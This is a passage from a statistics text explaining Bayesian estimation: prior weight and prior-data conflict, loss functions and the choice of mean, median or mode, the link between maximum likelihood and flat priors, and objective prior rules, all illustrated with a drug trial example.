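Other published methods give 26 or 57 for the same prior, because it is a mixture of two beta distributions and a + b no longer determines the count. Neuenschwander and colleagues propose a test. If a prior is worth m patients, then after N more patients the posterior should on average be worth m + N. Their measure passes, and the others they examined fail. They restrict the method to a single parameter. With several related parameters, even a conjugate prior's nominal count can be wrong. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) shows this for models of networks of correlated variables.

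A prior's weight also differs from its effect on a particular estimate. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020) use this distinction in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* to build measures that depend on the observed data. If 5 of the 12 patients had responded, Beta(8,12) would have moved the estimate by only one point, from 41.7% to 40.6%. With 3 responders it moves the estimate by nine points, although the prior has the weight of 20 patients in both cases.

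The mean and weight of a prior also don't determine its shape. Suppose that half of the earlier drugs had a response rate of 30% and the other half 50%. A prior that gives each rate a probability of one half has the same mean as Beta(8,12) and nearly the same standard deviation, 10 points. After 3 responses in 12 patients, it gives an estimate of 33.7%, close to the 34.4% from Beta(8,12). But it rules out every rate except 30% and 50%, so with 300 responders among 1,200 patients its estimate would be 30%, compared with 25.2% for Beta(8,12).

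### When prior and data disagree

Suppose that 11 of the 12 patients had responded. Under the Beta(8,12) prior, the probability of 11 or more responders was only 0.3%, so either the prior was badly wrong or something very unusual happened. Adding the counts gives Beta(19,13), with a mean of 59%, a compromise that neither the prior nor the data support. The prior put less than 4% of its probability above 60%, and a drug with a 59% response rate would produce 11 or more responders in fewer than 2% of trials.

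The conflict barely changes the posterior's spread. Its standard deviation is 8.5 points, compared with 8.3 after 3 responders. With a normal prior and normal data of known variance, the conflict has no effect on the spread, because the posterior variance depends on the number of readings, not their values. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) describes one remedy, which is to use a set of beta priors and report the range of results. With a suitably chosen set, the range widens when the data contradict the priors and narrows when they agree especially well.

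Another remedy is to build doubt into the prior. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) describes a mixture of an informative beta prior and a vague one. In the drug trial, an analyst might give Beta(8,12) a probability of 90% and the flat prior 10%. Bayes' theorem also updates these probabilities, according to how probable the result was under each component. After 3 responders, the probability of Beta(8,12) is 94%, and the estimate is 34.0%, almost the same as with Beta(8,12) alone. After 11 responders, its probability falls to 24% and the estimate rises to 79%. The posterior's standard deviation is then 14 points, which reflects the disagreement between the informative prior and the data.

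For a normal mean, the analyst can replace the normal prior with a heavier-tailed one, which gives more probability to values far from its centre. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2025) compare a normal, a double exponential and a Cauchy prior, scaled so that the middle half of each covers the same range. The table applies their comparison to the three blood pressure readings, whose average is 122.

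| Prior | Estimate if the prior's centre is 130 | Estimate if the prior's centre is 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 124.0 | 134.0 |
| Double exponential | 123.9 | 124.1 |
| Cauchy | 124.3 | 122.5 |

The normal prior moves the estimate a quarter of the way from the average of the readings to the prior's centre, however far apart they are. The double exponential prior never moves it by more than about two points. The Cauchy prior's pull first grows with the distance and then fades, until the estimate is nearly the average of the readings. The double exponential and Cauchy priors have no fixed weight, because their influence depends on the data. Sosa and colleagues cite a 1979 theorem of Diaconis and Ylvisaker, which implies that for normal data only a normal prior gives a posterior mean that is always the same weighted average of the prior's centre and the average of the readings.

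When the prior's centre is 130, the three estimates differ by less than half a point. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) requires a heavy-tailed prior to give similar results to the normal one when there is no conflict. It also assumes that the data are trustworthy, so it alters only the prior. If the analyst instead gave the heavy tails to the model of the readings and kept a normal prior, a severe conflict would lead to discounting the readings, which would be sensible if the blood pressure monitor was faulty. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review proofs that such models can reject one of the conflicting sources, but warn that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in everyday use. In simple models, the analyst's choice of tails determines in advance whether the prior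 or the data will prevail. Finding out which of them was wrong takes further evidence, such as a check of the monitor or a second trial.

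## How the loss function picks an estimate from the posterior

The posterior for the drug trial, Beta(11,21), puts about 95% of its probability between 19% and 51%. The second statistician reported its mean, 34.4%, but could also have reported its median or its peak. A loss function gives a reason to choose one of them.

A loss function L(t, θ) gives the cost of estimating t when the true value is θ. The analyst doesn't know θ, but the posterior gives a probability density for every possible value, so the analyst can average the cost over them:

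posterior expected loss of t = ∫ L(t, θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

The Bayes estimate is the value t that minimizes the average loss over the posterior distribution of θ. This average is over θ with the data fixed, whereas risk is the average loss over repeated samples with θ fixed.

### Mean, median and quantiles

Suppose the cost is the square of the error, (t − θ)². Write M for the posterior mean. The algebra that splits mean squared error into variance and squared bias also works when t is fixed and θ varies, and it gives

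expected loss = posterior variance + (t − M)².

The choice of estimate doesn't affect the posterior variance, so the expected loss is smallest at t = M, which is 34.4% in the drug trial. The expected loss there equals the variance, 0.0068. Reporting 25% instead would add 0.0088 to the expected loss, more than doubling it.

If the loss is the size of the error, |t − θ|, the best estimate t is the posterior median. Raising t by a small step h increases the loss by h if θ lies below t and reduces it by h if θ lies above. Raising t therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the posterior probability lies above t. For Beta(11,21) the median is about 34.0%.

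The same argument works when errors in one direction cost more. Suppose a hospital orders a follow-up medicine for the patients who will respond, and running short costs three times as much as having the same amount left over. Raising the estimate adds 1 unit of cost for every θ below it and saves 3 units for every θ above it. These balance when the posterior probability that θ is below the estimate is 3/(3 + 1), so the best estimate is the 75% quantile, about 40%, which matches the prior mean only by coincidence. If leftover medicine cost three times as much as a shortage, the best estimate from the same data and prior would be the 25% quantile, about 28.5%.

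### When the choice matters

The Beta(11,21) posterior has a mean of 34.4%, a median of 34.0% and a mode of 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Under squared error loss, reporting the median instead of the mean raises the expected loss by less than 0.2%, and reporting the mode raises it by 1.6%. The differences are small because the posterior is nearly symmetric. The textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* notes that all reasonable measures of location equal the centre when a distribution is symmetric.

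Under the hospital's three-to-one costs, the best estimate is the posterior's 75% quantile, which lies above the centre even when the posterior is symmetric. The distance between them grows with the posterior's width. With 300 responders among 1,200 patients, the unequal costs would raise the estimate by less than one percentage point.

When the posterior is skewed, different loss functions can give different estimates. Suppose that none of the 12 patients had a certain side effect, and that the doctors began with a flat prior for its rate. The posterior is Beta(1,13), with a mode of 0%, a median of 5.2% and a mean of 7.1%. If the loss from underestimating the rate is three times the loss from overestimating it by the same amount, the best estimate is 10.1%. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives an example with a wider gap, the square of a normal variable with mean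 zero. Its median is 0.455 times its mean, but if the loss is the size of the error divided by the estimate, the best estimate is 2.366 times the mean, about five times the median.

When the posterior has two peaks, its mean can be a value that the analyst knows to be wrong. The doctor who was sure that the response rate was either 25% or 40% ended with probabilities of 65% and 35%, and a posterior mean of about 30%. This mean minimises expected squared error because it is not very far from either possible rate.

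Two-peaked posteriors also occur in astronomy. A star's parallax, the small yearly shift in its apparent position, is inversely proportional to its distance. Astraatmadja and Bailer-Jones (2016), in *Estimating distances from parallaxes. II*, combined simulated parallaxes with a prior in which the density of stars falls exponentially with distance. When the measurement error was about 30% of the parallax, the posterior could have one peak near the distance implied by the measurement and another farther out, where the prior dominated. The first paper in their series, *Estimating distances from parallaxes* (2015), uses the nearer peak as the estimate because that peak comes from the data. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from any of the loss functions above.

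### The posterior mode and zero-one loss

Many textbooks justify the posterior mode by zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct estimate and 1 for a wrong one. This justification is sound for a discrete quantity because the expected loss of an estimate t is 1 minus the posterior probability of t. The best estimate is therefore the most probable value, which is 25% for the doctor choosing between 25% and 40%.

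For a continuous parameter, every exact value has probability zero, so every estimate has an expected loss of 1 and none is better than another. The textbooks therefore allow a tolerance δ. The loss is 0 if the error is smaller than δ and 1 otherwise, and the expected loss is

1 − P(t − δ < θ < t + δ | data).

The Bayes estimate is now the midpoint of the most probable interval of width 2δ. For Beta(11,21) it is 33.8% with a tolerance δ of 10 points, 33.5% with 5 points and 33.3% with 1 point, so it approaches the mode as δ shrinks. The usual argument for expecting this in every case is that the probability of a narrow interval is roughly its width times the density at its midpoint, so the most probable interval should close in on the point of highest density.

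The argument is wrong in general, as Bassett and Deride (2016) show in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*. For any given t the approximation becomes exact as δ shrinks, but it improves faster at some values of t than at others, and the location of the maximum can depend on the values where it improves slowly. Their counterexample is a density with a sharp spike of height 1 at θ = 0. It also has a flat-topped bump, about 1/2ⁿ wide and 1 − 1/2ⁿ high, just above each positive whole number n. The spike holds a third of the probability and the bumps hold the rest. No bump reaches a height of 1, so the mode is 0.

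With a tolerance of 1/128, the intervals are 1/64 wide. The spike is so steep that the average density over the interval around 0 is only 0.917. The sixth bump is 1/64 wide and 63/64 high, so an interval placed over it has an average density of at least 0.984. The Bayes estimate is therefore not 0. A smaller tolerance moves the estimate to a bump even farther out, and as δ shrinks to zero, the estimates go to infinity while the mode stays at 0.

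Bassett and Deride also give a condition that rules this out. For some height, the set of θ values where the posterior density exceeds that height must be bounded and contain an interval (or, with several parameters, a small ball). Then the estimates stay bounded as the tolerance shrinks, and any value they settle on is a posterior mode. The counterexample fails the condition because infinitely many bumps exceed any height below 1. Every single-peaked density satisfies it, and so does any reasonably well-behaved posterior for a parameter with a limited range, such as a response rate. The textbook claim therefore holds for the drug trial.

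The mode is the limit of a series of Bayes estimates, each for a different loss function, which is still a fairly weak result. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no single loss function has the mode as its only best estimate for every continuous density with one peak. The proof starts from a density that is almost flat between two values, so that a tiny change can move its peak from one point x₁ to another point x₂. If such a loss function existed, x₁ would have the lower expected loss before the change and x₂ after it, so in the limit of a perfectly flat density the two must have equal expected loss. This holds for every interval containing both points, and the proof uses that to show that the loss function cannot distinguish between x₁ and x₂.

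For any one posterior, an analyst can find a loss function that yields the mode. The mode of Beta(11,21) is its 46.6% quantile, so it is the best estimate if the loss per point of error is 14% higher for guessing too high than for guessing too low. Another posterior would need a different ratio of losses. Few people have the loss with a very small tolerance, which penalizes an error of 2 points as much as an error of 50.

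### The scale of the parameter

Instead of a response rate θ, the doctors could report the odds, θ/(1 − θ), or the logarithm of the odds, which many statistical models use. The table shows the posterior mean, median and mode calculated on each scale and converted back into a response rate.

| Scale | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 34.4% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Odds | 35.5% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
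| Log odds | 33.9% | 34.0% | 34.4% |

The posterior median marks the same point on the rate and odds scales because it depends only on order. Half of the probability lies below a rate of 34.0%, which corresponds to odds of 0.516, so half also lies below odds of 0.516. The same is true of any quantile on any scale that rises with θ.

The mean moves because equal increases in the rate raise the odds by growing amounts. Going from 30% to 40% raises the odds by 0.24, and going from 40% to 50% raises them by 0.33, so high rates count for more in the average. Squared error in the odds is a different loss from squared error in the rate, so it can have a different best estimate.

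The mode moves because a density is probability per unit of the scale. The odds scale stretches high rates over a longer distance, which lowers their density. The density of the odds is the density of θ multiplied by (1 − θ)², which moves the mode down to 31.3%. A likelihood has no such factor, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the same on every scale.

What counts as a small error also depends on the scale. Gneiting discusses a proposal from survival analysis to treat a predicted lifetime as accurate if it is within a factor of two of the actual one, so a prediction of 2 months is accurate if the patient dies between 1 and 4 months. This tolerance has a constant width only on a logarithmic scale, so the best estimate comes from the most probable interval of that width for the logarithm of the lifetime.

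*Estimating distances from parallaxes. V* (Bailer-Jones, Rybizki and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of distances to 1.47 billion stars, gives the median of each star's posterior. An earlier version gave the mode. The researchers switched because astronomers often convert distances to a logarithmic scale called the distance modulus, and the converted mode is not generally the mode on that scale.

Dividing the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information gives a ratio whose peak does not depend on the scale, because a change of scale multiplies the density and the square root by the same factor. The location of this peak is called the Wallace–Freeman estimate, and in the drug trial it is 33.9%. *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (Brand, 2024) derives this estimate from a few requirements on the loss function, for a class of problems that includes high-stakes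 decisions and scientific inference.

### Evidence without a decision

A scientist may object that loss functions belong in business, not research. A hospital that orders medicine can work out what its errors cost, but doctors who publish a response rate cannot, because hospitals, drug companies and regulators will all use the figure, and errors in it affect each of them differently. On this view, a publication should present the evidence and leave the losses to whoever acts on it.

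This is a good argument for publishing the whole posterior, or the likelihood. *Gaia Data Release 2* (2018), a guide for astronomers who use the Gaia satellite's parallaxes, recommends the mean, median and mode of a star's posterior only for an approximate idea of the distribution, and warns against using them to calculate other quantities, such as the star's velocity.

Publishing a single number still requires a loss function. Without one, the doctors would still have to choose between 33.3%, 34.0% and 34.4%, and calling the result the "best estimate" doesn't settle which. Gneiting shows how much this choice can matter in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of an asset's value. One forecaster knew exactly how the values arose and always forecast the true mean. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had by far the lowest average squared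 error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast, at 0.87 against the informed forecaster's 0.97.

Gneiting concludes that asking for a forecast is not meaningful without naming either the loss or the quantity wanted, such as the mean, and he sees the same problem in estimation. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by five measures of accuracy, including squared error and percentage error. No estimate can be best on both, because they are minimised by different features of the distribution.

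The objector could choose the estimate for another reason, as Bailer-Jones and colleagues chose the median for its behaviour under a change of scale. The choice still favours some users over others. The median suits a reader whose loss is proportional to the error and equal in both directions, but the hospital with three-to-one losses would order too little medicine if it used the median. Always reporting the mode is harder to defend, since no single loss function makes it the best estimate for every posterior.

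How much the choice of loss function matters depends on the posterior. For the response rate, the mean, median and mode are so close that the doctors could report any of them without harm. For the side effect that none of the 12 patients had, the mode is 0%, the median 5% and the mean 7%. If the doctors reported 0%, a patient deciding whether to take the drug would have good reason to ask why.

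## Maximum likelihood as the Bayesian estimate under a flat prior

The statistician who answered 25% used no prior, but a Bayesian can reach the same number. Suppose the prior has the same density c at every value of θ. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(θ | data) = c p(data | θ) / ∫ c p(data | θ) dθ = p(data | θ) / ∫ p(data | θ) dθ.

The constant cancels, so the posterior is the likelihood divided by a number that does not depend on θ. Dividing a curve by a positive number changes its height but not where it peaks, so the posterior mode equals the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the drug trial, the likelihood is 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ and the area under it is 1/13. The posterior is therefore 2,860 θ³(1 − θ)⁹, which is Beta(4,10), and both curves peak at 25%. The proof works for any model whose likelihood has a peak, and for any number of parameters.

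Maximum likelihood does equal the Bayesian estimate under a flat prior, but this result is much narrower than the conclusion some writers draw, that maximum likelihood is a part of Bayesian statistics. Osoba (2013), in *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms*, holds that the Bayesian approach "subsumes" the frequentist one. Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, reads the flat prior as the case in which the analyst has no specific prior knowledge. On this view, the statistician who divided 3 by 12 was a Bayesian who knew nothing about earlier drugs.

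### Only the peak matches

The mean of Beta(4,10) is 28.6%, as given by Laplace's rule of succession, and its median is 27.5%. A Bayesian with a flat prior who wants to minimize expected squared error will therefore report 28.6%, not the maximum-likelihood estimate of 25%. *To Bayes or Not To Bayes* (Fokoué, 2018) equates the posterior mean, the posterior mode and the maximum-likelihood estimate under a uniform prior, but its own formula for the posterior mean, (a + x)/(a + b + n), gives 4/14 here when a and b are both 1.

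With several unknowns, the identity holds only for the peak of the joint posterior. For the three blood pressure readings 118, 121 and 127, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ both unknown and a flat prior on each, the joint posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood values, μ = 122 and σ² = 14. To estimate σ alone, a Bayesian averages over μ, which leaves a posterior proportional to σ⁻² exp(−42/(2σ²)). This posterior peaks at σ² = 21, the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1 instead of n.

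Fisher ran into this problem in 1912, in his first paper on the method. According to Edwards's *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* (1997), a lecturer named T. L. Bennett had integrated over the mean to estimate the spread, and Fisher objected that the integration was illegitimate.

### A prior cannot be flat on every scale

The identity also depends on the scale. Changing from θ to the log odds, λ = log(θ/(1 − θ)), multiplies every density by dθ/dλ = θ(1 − θ). A prior that is flat in θ therefore peaks at even odds when expressed in λ. The posterior density of λ is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)¹⁰, which peaks at θ = 4/14, or 28.6%, rather than at 25%.

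A statistician could instead start with Haldane's prior, which is flat in the log odds. Expressed in θ, its density is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁸, which is Beta(3,9) and has mean 3/12. The posterior mode is 20% on the response-rate scale and 25% on the log-odds scale.

So 25% is the mode of the posterior under the flat prior and the mean of the posterior under Haldane's. The probability that the drug's response rate exceeds 40% is 17% under the flat prior but 12% under Haldane's. A reader who sees only the estimate of 25% cannot tell which of these beliefs, if either, the person who reported it held.

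Fisher's main argument against inverse probability in 1922 was that a flat prior depends on the scale used to measure the parameter. He replaced the response rate θ with an angle φ, where sin φ = 2θ − 1, and asked why a person who knew nothing should spread their probability evenly over θ and not over φ. A prior flat in θ gives a 10% chance that the response rate is below 10%, while a prior flat in φ gives about 20%. Fisher wrote that Bayes's postulate was "extremely arbitrary" and did not even give a unique solution.

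In 1930 Fisher explained why the argument from a flat prior nevertheless leads to maximum likelihood on every scale. Moving from θ to the log odds multiplies the posterior density by θ(1 − θ), which shifts the mode. If the analyst also replaces the prior that is flat in θ with one that is flat in the log odds, the density is multiplied by 1/[θ(1 − θ)] and the mode returns to 25%. The errors from two arbitrary steps, taking the mode and assuming a flat prior, cancel. Fisher added that if the posterior had any objective reality, people would surely have preferred its mean or median. He thought maximum likelihood had "no logical connection" with inverse probability and that the two were linked only by a historical accident, Gauss's derivation.

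Fisher's contemporaries found it hard to separate maximum likelihood from maximum probability under a flat prior. Edwards recounts that Karl Pearson's collaborators assumed in 1917 that Fisher had used Bayes's theorem to estimate a correlation. Fisher replied in 1921 that his criterion did not depend on any assumption about prior probabilities, which seems to contradict his 1922 admission that he had used inverse probability. Edwards reconciles the statements by suggesting that Fisher used "inverse probability" to mean comparing one parameter value with another, which needs no prior distribution. In 1932 Fisher wrote a paper to teach Haldane the difference between maximum probability and maximum likelihood, but Edwards thinks he never fully succeeded.

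Fisher's objection defeats the idea that a flat prior expresses ignorance, because anyone ignorant of θ is equally ignorant of its log odds, and a prior that is flat in one is not flat in the other. *A General Theory of Goodness of Fit in Likelihood Fits* raises this objection against physicists who assume a flat prior between limits they chose themselves. The objection does not affect a prior that describes actual knowledge. Converting Beta(8,12) to the log-odds scale changes its formula but not the probability of any range of rates, so the posterior is the same on either scale.

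### Improper priors and the normal mean

The area under 1/[θ(1 − θ)] between 0 and 1 is infinite, so no constant can scale Haldane's prior to a total probability of one. Statisticians call such a prior improper. They often use it in Bayes' theorem anyway and accept the result if the area under the posterior is finite, as it is for 3 responders among 12 patients. For the side effect that none of the 12 patients had, the posterior would be proportional to (1 − θ)¹¹/θ, which has infinite area near zero and therefore has no mean or median. Berger, Bernardo and Sun remark that applying Bayes' theorem to improper priors is "not obviously justifiable".

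One justification treats an improper prior as the limit of proper ones. Beta(ε, ε) is proper for any positive ε, and the posterior mean after the drug trial is (3 + ε)/(12 + 2ε), which approaches 25% as ε shrinks. But Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts over 95% of its probability on response rates below 1% or above 99%. A Bayesian who uses such a prior to match maximum likelihood therefore starts out almost certain that the drug helps nearly everyone or nearly no one. The estimate is sensible only because the trial had both responders and non-responders, which contradicts that expectation.

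The limit looks more natural for a normal mean. The three blood pressure readings each had a known variance of 36, and a normal prior centred on 130 with a standard deviation of 6 gave an estimate of 124. With a prior standard deviation of 60, the estimate is 122.03. As the prior standard deviation grows without limit, the prior's precision falls to zero, and the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean 122 and variance 36/3 = 12. The mean, median and mode of this distribution all equal the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its standard deviation, about 3.5, equals the frequentist standard error.

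The limiting prior has a constant density over the whole number line and is improper. Kass and Wasserman (1996) report in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that Jeffreys routinely used this prior and saw no fundamental difficulty in its infinite area. The case for treating the two methods as equivalent is strongest here, since they agree on both the estimate and its precision. This agreement depends on measuring blood pressure on its ordinary scale, because a prior that is flat in μ is not flat in log μ.

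When there are many means, a flat prior on each can make the Bayesian estimate of the sum of their squares much too high. Suppose researchers measure the effects of ten drugs, where each measurement has a variance of 1, and put a flat prior on each true effect. The posterior mean of each squared effect is the squared measurement plus 1, so the posterior mean of their sum is the sum of the squared measurements plus 10. If none of the drugs has any effect, the true sum is 0, but the squared measurements add up to 10 on average, so the Bayesian estimate averages 20. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sum of the squared measurements, which averages 10. This is also too high, but by half as much.

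The error comes from the prior. Under a flat density in ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The researchers meant to be vague about each drug, but their prior puts far more weight on a large total effect than on a small one.

### Rules for representing ignorance

If a prior that is flat on an arbitrary scale is not good enough, we might look for a rule for choosing the prior of a person who knows nothing. Laplace's rule, later called the principle of indifference or of insufficient reason, gives equal probabilities to all cases unless there is a reason to favour one. It works for a die, where the cases are obvious, but Fisher pointed out that otherwise the answer depends on how one divides the cases.

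The doctor who gave response rates of 25% and 40% a probability of one half each ended with 65% for the lower rate. If the doctor then notices that a 40% rate could have two different biological mechanisms, and gives the three cases equal probability, the lower rate's prior probability falls to one third and its posterior probability to 48%, even though the trial result is the same and does not depend on which mechanism produces the 40% rate.

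Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, solved the problem of scale by making the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, √I(θ). If φ is another measure of the same quantity, the information about φ is I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so its square root is √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|. Densities change in the same way when the scale changes, so applying the rule on either scale gives the same prior.

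For the drug trial, I(θ) is n/[θ(1 − θ)]. The prior is proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)], which is Beta(½,½), and the posterior mean is 3.5/13, or 26.9%. This prior is flat on the scale of Fisher's angle φ, where the information is the same at every value. Fisher used that scale in 1922 to show how arbitrary a flat prior was.

Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, stress that Jeffreys built his priors on measures of divergence between distributions. Two response rates are far apart in this sense if they are easy to tell apart in a trial. Rates of 1% and 2% are about four times as far apart as rates of 50% and 51%, so the prior gives the first range about four times as much probability as the second.

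Jeffreys's rule can go wrong when there are several parameters, as Jeffreys saw. Applied to many unknown normal means with a common unknown variance, it makes the uncertainty about each mean depend only on the total number of observations. In an example from Kass and Wasserman with 30 observations, a mean would be no more uncertain if it were one of ten unknown means than if it were the only one, given the same sample mean and pooled variance. Jeffreys called this unacceptable and treated location parameters separately. The rule also makes the prior depend on how the doctors decided when to stop the trial, because Fisher information averages over the samples the trial might have produced.

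Jeffreys also changed his mind about what such priors mean. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on a given set of data, and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". By the 1950s he thought that, if several rules proved equally good, an international agreement could settle the choice, as with units of measurement. When Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?" Settling the choice by agreement rescues the rule, but it gives up the claim that the resulting prior represents ignorance.

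José Bernardo developed this idea into reference priors, which he describes in *Reference Analysis* as proposed standards for scientific communication rather than as personal beliefs. The method chooses the prior to which an unlimited amount of data would be expected to add the most information. For a single response rate, this is again Beta(½,½).

With several parameters, the analyst names the quantity of interest and handles the others in sequence, which avoids some of the paradoxes of Jeffreys's general rule. However, the prior then depends on the question. A researcher who wants the effect of one drug and a researcher who wants the total effect of ten start from different priors, even if they know exactly the same things. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a prior describes someone's knowledge, but it is not a problem if the prior is only a convention.

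In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the American physicist Edwin Jaynes required that two people with the same information assign the same prior. He proposed choosing, among all the distributions that fit the information, the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With a finite list of cases and no other information, this gives Laplace's equal probabilities. The method can also use partial knowledge if it is "testable", meaning that one can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. As an example of information that is not testable, Jaynes gave the report that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might exceed 100.

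Suppose the doctors know only that the prior mean should be 40%. Maximum entropy on the θ scale gives a density proportional to exp(−1.23θ), and the posterior mean after the trial is about 27%. The flat prior gives a higher posterior mean, 28.6%, because its own mean is 50%.

Jaynes acknowledged that for a continuous parameter the result changes with the scale. To fix this, he looked for transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one and required the prior to stay the same under them. For example, requiring the prior to stay the same when the zero point of a measurement shifts leads to a flat prior for a location. For an unknown probability of success, his argument leads to Haldane's prior.

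The rules thus give three different priors for the same lack of knowledge about a response rate. The table shows the result for 3 responders among 12 patients, with the posterior mode taken on the θ scale.

| Prior | Rule behind it | Posterior | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | Laplace's indifference | Beta(4,10) | 25.0% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Beta(½,½) | Jeffreys's rule, reference prior | Beta(3.5,9.5) | 22.7% | 25.7% | 26.9% |
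| Haldane's | Jaynes's transformations | Beta(3,9) | 20.0% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

The means differ by less than 4 percentage points, which matters little when the posterior standard deviation is about 12. The choice of prior matters more for the side effect that none of the 12 patients had. The flat prior gives a mean of 7.1%, Jeffreys's prior gives 3.8%, and Haldane's prior gives no proper posterior.

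Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) asked Bernardo whether people who use "non-informative" priors are dishonest Bayesians. He replied that they are not, but that too often they don't know precisely what their priors imply. Kass and Wasserman consider Jeffreys's rules reasonable in large samples, but warn against trusting any default prior when there are few observations per parameter. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues recommend subjective priors when expert knowledge is available, and default priors when it is too hard or slow to collect.

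### Does the Bayesian framework contain maximum likelihood?

On any chosen scale, the maximum-likelihood estimate provably equals the posterior mode under a prior that is flat on that scale. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) states only this numerical agreement, as a special case.

A stronger version follows from Jeffreys's rule. If the prior is proportional to √I(θ), dividing by √I(θ) in the Wallace–Freeman estimate cancels the prior and leaves the likelihood. A Bayesian who uses Jeffreys's prior and reports the Wallace–Freeman estimate will therefore agree with maximum likelihood on every scale, wherever the information is positive and finite. This answers Fisher's complaint that the agreement depends on two errors that cancel. However, the result applies only to a Bayesian who wants the Wallace–Freeman estimate, and one with squared-error loss does not.

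The match between maximum likelihood and a Bayesian estimate under a flat prior does not justify maximum likelihood, because almost any estimate is Bayesian under some prior. For example, a rule that always estimates 40%, whatever the data, is the Bayes estimate under a prior that puts all its probability on 40%, but that does not make it a good rule. A Bayesian derivation supports an estimate only if the prior and the loss function are reasonable for the problem. For the posterior mode under a flat prior, both are doubtful. Whether a prior is flat depends on the parameter's scale. The mode is at best a limit of Bayes estimates as the loss function's tolerance for error shrinks to zero, and Bassett and Deride showed that these estimates do not always converge to the mode.

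The frequentist reports 25% because of how the proportion of responders behaves over repeated trials, which does not depend on what anyone believed beforehand. The flat prior implies definite beliefs, such as a 50% chance before the trial that the drug helps more than half of patients. A doctor who knows that few drugs of this kind help that many would reject the flat prior, but can still accept that 3/12 is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points.

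The phrase "no prior information" is also wrong for the trial. Both statisticians knew about the earlier drugs, and one chose to leave them out. A statistician can legitimately report what the trial alone shows, so that readers can combine it with their own knowledge, without believing that every response rate is equally probable.

The Bayesian comparison is still a useful check on how people use the estimate. A hospital that orders medicine for 25% of its patients, and whose loss is proportional to the square of its error, acts as someone with Haldane's prior would. If its doctors think that prior absurd, they have a reason to order a different amount, even though the calculation of 3/12 was correct.

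## When there is enough data for the prior not to matter

Suppose the doctors treat more patients after the first 12, and the response rate stays at 25%. The table gives the posterior mean under the flat prior, Beta(1,1), and under Beta(8,12), which has a mean of 40% and as much weight as data from 20 patients.

| Patients | Responders | Maximum likelihood | Beta(1,1) | Beta(8,12) | Standard error |
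|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| 120 | 30 | 0.250 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.040 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.0125 |

The prior's share of the posterior mean is m/(m + n), so Beta(8,12) shifts the estimate by 20/(20 + n) × 0.15, or roughly 3/n in a large trial. The standard error, 0.433/√n, falls more slowly. The shift is therefore 75% of the standard error with 12 patients, 54% with 120, 20% with 1,200 and 2% with 120,000.

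Yuan (2009), in *Bayesian Frequentist Hybrid Inference*, proves a general version for smooth models. The errors of the maximum-likelihood estimate and the Bayes estimate share the same leading term, of order 1/√n, and the prior enters only at order 1/n. This happens for the posterior mode because the slopes of the log-likelihood and the log prior cancel there. Near its peak, the log-likelihood has a slope of about −I(θ) times the distance from the peak, where I(θ) is the Fisher information in the whole sample, so the prior moves the mode by about its own log slope divided by I(θ). The information grows with the number of patients, while the prior's slope at a given rate stays the same. At a rate of 25%, the log of the Beta(8,12) density has a slope of 7/0.25 − 11/0.75, or 13.3. With 1,200 patients the information is 6,400, and the mode moves by about 0.002.

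The results above keep the prior fixed while the sample grows. Whether 1,200 patients are enough depends on the weight of the prior. Under Beta(800,1200), which also has a mean of 40% but the weight of 2,000 patients, 300 responders among 1,200 give an estimate of 34.4%, the same as Beta(8,12) gave after 12 patients.

### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesians who trust their prior can expect to reach the truth eventually. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the exact statement. Apart from a technical condition, the theorem requires only that different values of θ give the data different distributions. The posterior then concentrates at the true value θ₀ for every θ₀ in some set of prior probability 1. That is, if the observations are independent draws from the model at θ₀, then with probability 1 the posterior probability of every neighbourhood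 of θ₀ tends to 1 as the sample grows. The posterior mean also tends to θ₀ if the prior mean is finite.

The proof uses the fact that the posterior mean is the expected value of θ given the data so far. As the data accumulate, these expected values converge to the expected value of θ given an infinite series of observations. An infinite series of patients would determine the response rate exactly, so the limit is θ₀.

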